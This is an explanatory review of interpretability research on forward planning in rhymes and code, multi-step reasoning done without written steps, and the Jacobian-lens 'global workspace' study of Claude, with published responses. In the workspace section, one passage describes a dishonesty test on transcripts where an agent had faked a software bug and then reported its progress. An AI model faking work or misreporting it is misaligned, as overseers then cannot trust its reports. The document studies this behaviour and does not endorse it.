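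They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the carrot line, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. The model combined the cues for sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") only at the last word, so a rhyme that makes sense is not in itself evidence that the model planned it.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. The researchers took 60 short Python problems that it could solve and managed to classify 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second item. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which it needed because it was going to add an instruction containing "1", Python's number for the second item. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the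 program failed.

The base version of the model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, the task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, for which the right formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The model had features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, it wrote the right one. As with "rabbit" and "habit", two plans were active together and the outcome depended on their strength, so any comparison the model made between them was poor.

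The test probably counts too much as planning. In the tuned model's solution to the tetrahedral problem, the earliest feature the test counted as part of the plan was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions, before the model had processed what it was supposed to find. A feature there can affect the result without being a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing anything that helps the model solve the problem could change several tokens and remove a later token.

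### Looking for planned rhymes in other models

Studies published in 2026 agree that the end of the first line influences the rhyme, but disagree about how much planning this involves. They distinguish forward planning from backward planning, which Claude did together. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a particular word or rhyme to appear later. In backward planning, that representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that ending.

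Maar and colleagues found signs of both forward and backward planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all of them. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which shows that the rhyme had influenced the earlier words of the second line.

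An effect from changing the activations at the last word before the newline is weaker evidence of a plan than an effect from changing them at the newline itself. A model that improvises still has to retrieve the word it must rhyme with, so changing the activations at that word will change what it retrieves. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this difference directly in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes predicted the rhyme from activity at the newline, more accurately in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer, Gemma 3 27B followed the new rhyme in 63% of its lines. The other models did so in at most 7%, even when Ma and Rui replaced the newline's activity in every layer. Those models held information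 about the rhyme at the newline but still took the rhyme from the word at the end of the first line.

In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads copy information from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30 of 62. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, doesn't use the newline this way. The interventions used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are imprecise. They also tested only whether a line ended in the right sound, which requires a less specific plan than Claude's choice of a particular word.

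*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. The larger models generated most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, then detected that the line was nearly over and retrieved the sound they needed from earlier in the couplet. Steering the models at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, but didn't make the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme better.

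This need not conflict with the result from 23 models, because the two tests measure different things. A line can lead towards its rhyme in just its last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found features that did this in a minority of couplets, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Both results would make sense if the preparation usually covered a short phrase.

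Jacopin could not reproduce the newline result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the newline usually made it the first word of the next line without changing the rhyme. In one version of the experiment, this happened in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and ends in the poem's own rhyme. The injected features were found by searching for ones that promote rhyming words, not by tracing a finished line backwards, so the search could have missed a plan. Jacopin therefore replaced all the activity at the newline in Gemma 2 2B with activity from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be chance. Jacopin takes the result as a limit on where the finding applies, since Claude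 3.5 Haiku is much larger.

There is little evidence that language models plan further ahead than a line of verse. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about tokens much further ahead. The task seems to matter a great deal, since a rhyme fixes only one later word while a path can fail at any step.

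### Computed for later, or useful later by accident

Training rewards a model for predicting each next token, so it is not obvious why the model would compute a word it won't need until the end of a line. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the present token. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and some of this also happens to be useful later.

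Pre-caching is possible because of how training works. The loss, which measures prediction error, is a sum over all positions, and what the model computes at position i can affect the loss at every later position j through attention. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, ordinary training follows the gradient

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss at position i. The second term rewards preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues removed it, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the resulting models were.

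They first built an artificial task in which a two-layer model had to apply a function to each of the last ten inputs and add up the results. Computing each value as its input arrives is much easier than computing all ten at the end, even though the value has no use at that point. Ordinary models learned to do this and made very small errors. Myopic models did little better than a model that always answered zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

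Pre-caching mattered much less for natural language. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions reached only 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier computation came without pre-caching. But in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports mixed results. Tiny models trained on children's stories did much worse with myopic training (a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53). But in Gemma 2 2B, the features that affected later predictions most, relative to their effect on the next one, tended to be less useful for decoding upcoming tokens from the model's activations. The researchers see this as strong evidence that such lookahead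 comes from breadcrumbs.

They also describe a third possibility. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use. This might explain why so many models hold rhyme information at the newline without using it there.

A breadcrumb can still represent a future word. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model usually did, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Because these features help predict "an" as well as "accountant", the model can look ahead without pre-caching. The same applies to every case that passes Nainani and colleagues' test, because it requires the planned token to affect the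 very next one.

Claude's rhyme looks more like pre-caching. "Rabbit" helps little in predicting "His", the first word of the line, but helps a great deal six words later. It may still influence how the line opens, though. Also, none of the myopic training experiments involved rhymes or a model of Claude's size.

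## Two-step questions answered without writing the middle step

Unlike a planned rhyme, some intermediate results never appear in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer depends on the state being Texas, but the model doesn't write "Texas". If it works out the answer in two steps, both take place inside the network. Researchers call this a two-hop question, with one hop for each fact the model has to look up. They call Texas, the result of the first hop, the bridge entity.

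### Three routes to Austin

A forward pass could reach "Austin" by identifying Texas as the state Dallas is in and then retrieving the capital of Texas. It could also skip Texas, since Dallas and Austin appear together in so many texts that training may have linked them directly. Or it could do both, with each route adding to the score for "Austin".

In an attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut in the same pass. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together raised the score for "Austin". When the team suppressed features in Claude itself, the effects matched the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing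 the capital-naming features made it write something that was not a capital.

When researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, its answer changed to "Sacramento", even though the prompt still said "Dallas". A direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so part of the network must look up the capital of whatever state the first step supplies. It is still unclear how much the direct link normally contributes, because the injected features may simply have outweighed it. Some other swaps, involving places that are not US states, needed a stronger injection, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into the mechanism. Researchers have since used the Jacobian lens to swap intermediate concepts in Claude as well.

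The team's method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The Dallas result therefore shows that two-step recall happens in Claude, but not how common it is.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model worked out the middle step, because a shortcut can produce the same answer. In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues found partial evidence for the two-step route in other models, with better support for the first step than for the second. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a later paper by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, tested models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it has often seen those words near the actress's name, or because that is a common answer to questions about countries. The researchers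 therefore left out every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, a rule that would also exclude the question about Dallas and Austin.

### When the bridge arrives too late

Models often recall both facts correctly but fail to combine them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on a standard set of two-step questions. The model answered each single fact correctly for 1,029 of these questions, but got 420 of those 1,029 two-step questions wrong.

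Biran and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model can fail these questions because it finishes the first step too late. Suppose a model has 30 layers, and layers 8 to 15 turn "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin". The early layers retrieve facts about Dallas at the position of that word. If they have retrieved Texas by layer 6, an attention head can carry it to the end of the sentence in time for the second lookup. If Texas appears only at layer 18, layers 8 to 15 have already run, and nothing can send Texas back to them within the same pass. Writing the word "Texas" solves the problem, because the new token passes through layers 8 to 15.

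Biran and colleagues tested this by copying the vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process it again. The models then answered more of the questions correctly. Because this was an intervention, the result is good evidence that the necessary information was present but had arrived in too late a layer to be used.

### Facts that a model learned separately

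In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) prevented shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no earlier text could have linked the subject of a question to its answer. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they answered directly. They could answer directly when the first fact was invented and the second was real.

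An experiment with a much smaller model suggests why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. The training data included every fact on its own, but two-step questions about only some of them.

 

After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if their second fact had been used as the second step of other questions in training. The first fact did not need to have appeared in a two-step question. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

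The researchers then traced the computation through the layers. The bridge entity is present at the position of the first relation by layer 5, and the layers above carry out the second lookup. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A fact that appeared in training only on its own is therefore available in the lower layers, which have finished by the time the bridge entity is available. Consistent with this account, accuracy rose substantially when the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of words. It also rose when the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, which makes the same stored facts available in both halves of the network.

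This would explain the pattern in GPT-4o and Llama. A real fact has probably served as a second step somewhere in their vast training data, but an invented one has not. But results from an eight-layer model trained on artificial facts are weak evidence about GPT-4o.

Models may not resolve the steps of longer questions in order. Liu and colleagues inserted vectors from a model's activity into a different prompt and used what the model wrote to find the earliest layer at which they could read each entity. On four-step questions in Llama 3, they could read the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity at the subject's position only from layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-step questions. In their view, the early layers recall many related facts at once, and later attention heads extract the relevant ones. A memorized shortcut would also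 make the answer appear early, and they treat shortcuts as one form of this broad recall.

### How many steps current models manage

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured how well leading models combine real facts when they must answer immediately. In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). Some prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, which gives the model more positions to compute at without stating any part of the solution.

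| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, reached 9.7% on two steps and 3.9% on three. Every model was at or near chance on four.

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and he paired largely unrelated facts to make a memorized link unlikely. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may recognize as a name for Andrew Johnson without a separate lookup. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted every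 answer that came back with reasoning attached as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

A related test shows that the difficulty lies in doing the steps in sequence. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. The model can look up both numbers in parallel. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3%, although the extra lookup is easy on its own. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

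Accuracy also depends on where the facts are. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models, with reasoning switched off, on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. It kept only chains whose individual facts the model knew, and removed those in which a direct link would let the model skip a step. When recalling the facts from memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

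The same models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. They answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of three-step ones. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% at four steps, 58% at five and 29% at six. We would expect such an advantage if the models' difficulty comes from facts being stored in the wrong layers, because attention heads in many layers can fetch a fact from the prompt, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers where training put it.

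OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new prompts to compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that neither model used any reasoning tokens. In one group of questions, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each later version adds a step by describing the starting point less directly: Belgrade becomes the last national capital down the Danube, the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and Ulm becomes Einstein's birthplace.

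| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The sample is small and unsystematic, but the questions are new, so the models could not have memorized the answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that, on a separate lookup task, Astra had perfect accuracy on chains of up to ten steps and GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall.

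These results may not describe an ordinary forward pass. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI has begun to use recurrent depth, running some layers more than once. Subramani suspects this helps by giving the model another chance to retrieve facts from early layers. Accuracy can also overstate how many steps a model carries out. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* notes that on some long but simple tests, Astra seems to predict the result by statistical tricks without working through every step.

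### Steps without alternatives

To get from Dallas to Austin, the network retrieves the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then looks up the capital of Texas. The second step uses the result of the first, but the network considers no alternatives at either step. In Sloman's terms this is a chain of internal reactions, and more lookups would not make it deliberative.

Two-step recall partly meets the third and fourth criteria, building structures and keeping them in a temporary store. The residual stream holds the bridge entity until the second step needs it, and the California swap shows that the second step can work with a different entity in the same role. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their small model. Once the model had trained long enough, it still gave the right answer when they replaced the vector for a bridge entity with a vector for the same entity taken from an unrelated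 fact. A deliberating system could use such interchangeable parts, but a system that only follows chains can use them too.

A question with several candidate answers does not necessarily require deliberation. To name the US state that borders both Texas and Arizona, a person might list the neighbours of Texas and check each one. A network could get the answer without checking any of them. "Texas" would raise the scores of its four neighbours, "Arizona" would raise the scores of its own, and New Mexico would score highest because both words raise its score. This is a competition between triggered responses, so it is proto-deliberative. The broad recall and later extraction that Liu and colleagues describe could work the same way.

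An older result looks more like a model revising an initial answer. Hu and Franke (2024), in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, gave language models puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When Hu and Franke decoded the models' preferences layer by layer, the early layers favoured the intuitive answer even when the final output was correct. They call this evidence suggestive. It shows one answer overtaking another, which could happen because the network tested and rejected the first answer, or because the computation supporting the second took more layers to finish.

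Detkov and colleagues also tested models on a task with branching. They gave them a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points, with about three links per point, and asked for a point exactly two links from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two links away only 9–40% of the time. Random guessing would be right about one time in seven. The same models had followed two-step chains in the prompt without error, so branching may be part of the difficulty, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

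The number of steps a network can take in a row still limits how much deliberation a single pass could contain. To choose between two options by their outcomes, the network has to work out each outcome and then compare them. Greenblatt's sums suggest that it could work out both outcomes in parallel. But if a model can do only two or three lookups in a row, it would have to reach each outcome within a step or two to leave enough layers for the comparison.

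## The internal activity that Claude's unwritten reasoning depends on

When Claude names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first works out that the state is Texas. The idea of Texas takes up only a small part of Claude's internal activity, and much of the rest concerns grammar, punctuation and similar details of the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) argues that unwritten intermediate steps like this one share a format that most of the other activity lacks, and that Claude needs this format for some tasks but not for others. If so, the boundary between reactive and deliberative processing might fall within the forward pass rather than between the forward pass and the written reasoning.

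### Global workspace theory

The study takes its main idea from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of how some information in the brain becomes conscious while most doesn't. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors so that any of them can use it. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter. A practised driver, for instance, can change gear without thinking about it, but has to bring the gear to mind to tell a passenger which one the car is in. Here "conscious" is a functional term, meaning that the information is available for speech, reasoning and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues take no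 position on whether Claude experiences anything.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put into words what they are conscious of. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, whether or not that word comes next.

Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final vector changes for each number nudged. On a single text it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to call for, so the team averaged it over 1,000 texts:

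J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h is the residual stream and E is the average over texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. To read a vector from the middle of the network, they apply

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into a score for every token, and norm is a rescaling step just before it. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

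The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J_ℓ and reads a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the final layer. It works well in late layers but badly in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and it tends to show the answer without the steps before it. On a question whose middle step was "Mars" and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

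At each layer, the lens assigns every token its own direction, a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of these vectors could reproduce any activity. The J-space therefore consists only of mixtures of a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

The lens also lets researchers edit what it reads. To remove a concept, they delete the part of the residual stream that lies along its J-lens vector. To swap two concepts, they measure how much of each the stream contains and exchange the amounts:

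h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c).

The columns of V are the two J-lens vectors, c holds their coefficients, and σ swaps those coefficients. The swap leaves anything orthogonal to both vectors unchanged.

### From eight legs to six

Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the experiments, completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to "6".

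Planned rhymes behave similarly. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens shows "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" makes the line end in "morning light", so it also changes the word before the rhyme, as suppressing "rabbit" did in Lindsey and colleagues' carrot couplet.

The researchers tested how reliable such swaps are by writing 50 two-step questions and replacing each middle step with a randomly chosen concept of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

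These results could be misleading if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer, "8". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer.

The team also tested whether activity in the J-space caused the model's answers or merely accompanied the activity that did. Without using the lens, they built a second representation of each middle step by averaging the model's activity over many prompts that imply the same thing. Only about 10–15% of this representation's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that part redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its normal level, swapping the remainder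 redirected only 6% of answers, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

The lens shows several steps in a row when Opus 4.5 correctly answers a longer calculation, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", with 49. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 to compare models of different depth. The first intermediate result, 21, reaches the top of the lens's list around layer 71. The second, 42, follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that each number matters to the calculation at the depth where the lens detects it.

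The model can also do a calculation unrelated to what it is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". None of the calculation appeared in the copied sentence.

### One concept, many uses

If the J-space is a workspace, different processes should be able to use the same entry. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers tested this with prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They replaced the J-space entry for "France" with "China", making the same edit each time, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The paper points out that if the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could have changed at most one of the answers.

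The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may not match the vector for the number's name.

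The network's weights also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, an MLP amplifies J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads specialises in carrying them from one token to another. When the team planted a concept in the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought, the model named the concept in 54% of trials. Switching off the most specialised 1% of heads reduced this to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it.

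If the model reasons with things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect. They tested it, without asking for any reflection, on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and now had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07, down from 0.25 before the training. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22 but made no difference to the model without this training.

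### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The strongest evidence for a division within the forward pass comes from tasks that need the same information but use it differently. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question. In another, the model read text broken into lines of even length, and a swap in the J-space changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties.

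| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text, breaking lines as before | Usual line break | Same line break |

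The same pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The model has to use the fact that a text is Spanish to continue it, and has to track a line's length to break it in the right place. It evidently does both without the J-space, but it needs the J-space to report either fact or to use it for something the question has just specified.

The line count was almost entirely absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the text, and appeared when a question required it. "Spanish", however, was in the J-space during all the language tasks, even those in which the model didn't use it there. So, as with a probe, a word's presence in the lens's list doesn't prove that the model is using the concept.

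### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed J-space activity broadly, deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the intact model was likely to say next, so that the test would measure damage to reasoning rather than to speech. Widening the band made the ablation stronger. The model's predictions on ordinary text stayed mostly the same.

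They then ran fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest ablation had almost no effect on five of them: answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. On seven others, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. Its score on two-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

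Gurnee and colleagues see a split between shallow tasks and those that require the model to infer something and build on it. Whether the model has to produce its own answer separates the tasks about as well. It does in all seven fragile tasks, while in the five robust ones the prompt contains the answer or the model picks from a few fixed labels. Performance on trivia questions suffered even though they require recalling only a single fact. But producing text can't be the whole explanation, because the model still wrote fluently.

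The other two tasks both used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. The ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the written text holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If a problem requires adding 4 and 17 and doubling the result, a model that answers directly has to hold 21 in its activations until a later layer can double it. A model that has written "21" can read it back from the text and then double it.

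The procedure may have widened the gap because it left intact any words the model was about to output. A model writing out its working therefore kept "21" when it needed to write it, but the ablation could delete "21" from a model answering directly, which was not about to output it.

### What the lens leaves out

The J-space holds little at once. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a token, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. They represent fewer separate ideas, because several vectors often belong to the same one. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, it detected nearly all of them, including animals that had not yet appeared in the list. The model was apparently representing the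 category rather than the individual words.

The lens gives meaningful readings only from about layer 38 to layer 92. Its lists are mostly noise in earlier layers and show little except the next token in later ones. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read them.

It also finds only concepts whose names are a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot". For longer words, the team built a variant called the "template lens" by averaging the model's activity just before it would say each word. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven on a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German. But this method sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

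The lens treats the J-space as a bag of words, which is a more serious limitation for judging deliberation. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether or how the model connects them. The lens therefore can't show whether the model meets the third criterion for deliberation, which requires structured descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what mechanism brings a concept into the J-space when a task needs it.

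### Responses to the study

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory's account of how neurons produce the workspace, wrote a commentary at Anthropic's invitation, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They hold that a conscious machine would need both globally available information and the ability to monitor itself. They think the J-space makes information globally available, and they see preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

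They also list differences from the brain. When a person becomes aware of a stimulus, activity jumps after about a quarter of a second to a strong, sustained state across many regions. A stimulus that falls short causes a brief local response that dies away. The theory calls this jump ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache's first draft noted that nobody had shown it in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then added a test. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors,

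(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

and varied α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the model's activity followed the blend smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. The measurement didn't rely on the lens, so it is also independent evidence that something changes in the network at that depth.

The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops between regions, but a standard transformer has no loops within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that transformers "only process information in a reactive mode". They are referring to the absence of self-sustaining activity, which Claude also lacks. Sloman uses "reactive" differently, for mechanisms that don't compare alternatives. A network without loops could compare alternatives if it had enough layers.

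They acknowledge two qualifications. Depth may substitute for time, because successive layers carry out successive steps, as in the sum that went from 21 to 42 to 49. Each token the model writes also becomes input to the next pass, which forms a kind of loop. Gurnee and colleagues add that a network without loops can imitate one with loops for as many steps as it has layers.

Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test from research on animal learning, in which the animal must link two stimuli separated by a short gap. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the study, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. This would suggest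 that the J-space helps to keep information available across gaps in time, as a temporary store should.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning, and the commentators find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that decide what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream has the structure described by global workspace theory, including separate modules that all receive the same broadcast. The commentators see signs of a unified stream but aren't convinced, because the lens selects vectors for their influence on later words and could therefore be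 picking out many unrelated representations that each have wide influence.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to repeat the experiments with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results were mixed:

- Swapping a concept changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Telling the model what to think about changed the J-space with moderate success.
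- Tests in which the middle step was in another language worked.
- The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed.
- On two-step questions, swapping the middle step worked, but swapping the answer always worked better.

Nanda thinks errors in the replication or a weaker model could explain the failures. For the two-step questions, he suspects the facts were too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then add "French" to "capital" in one step, and editing "France" would work even though the model never chained two lookups. He doubts that this explains the results in Claude, where swapping the middle step took effect first. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives imperfect access to it, but he doesn't judge whether it should be called a global workspace.

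### Does flexible use amount to comparing alternatives?

Anthropic describes the J-space as a "privileged mental workspace that can be used for deliberate reasoning", surrounded by automatic processing. That would put the boundary inside the forward pass, between processes that use the J-space and those that don't. The Spanish and line-length experiments are good evidence for a boundary there, because the same edit to a fact changes some uses of it but not others.

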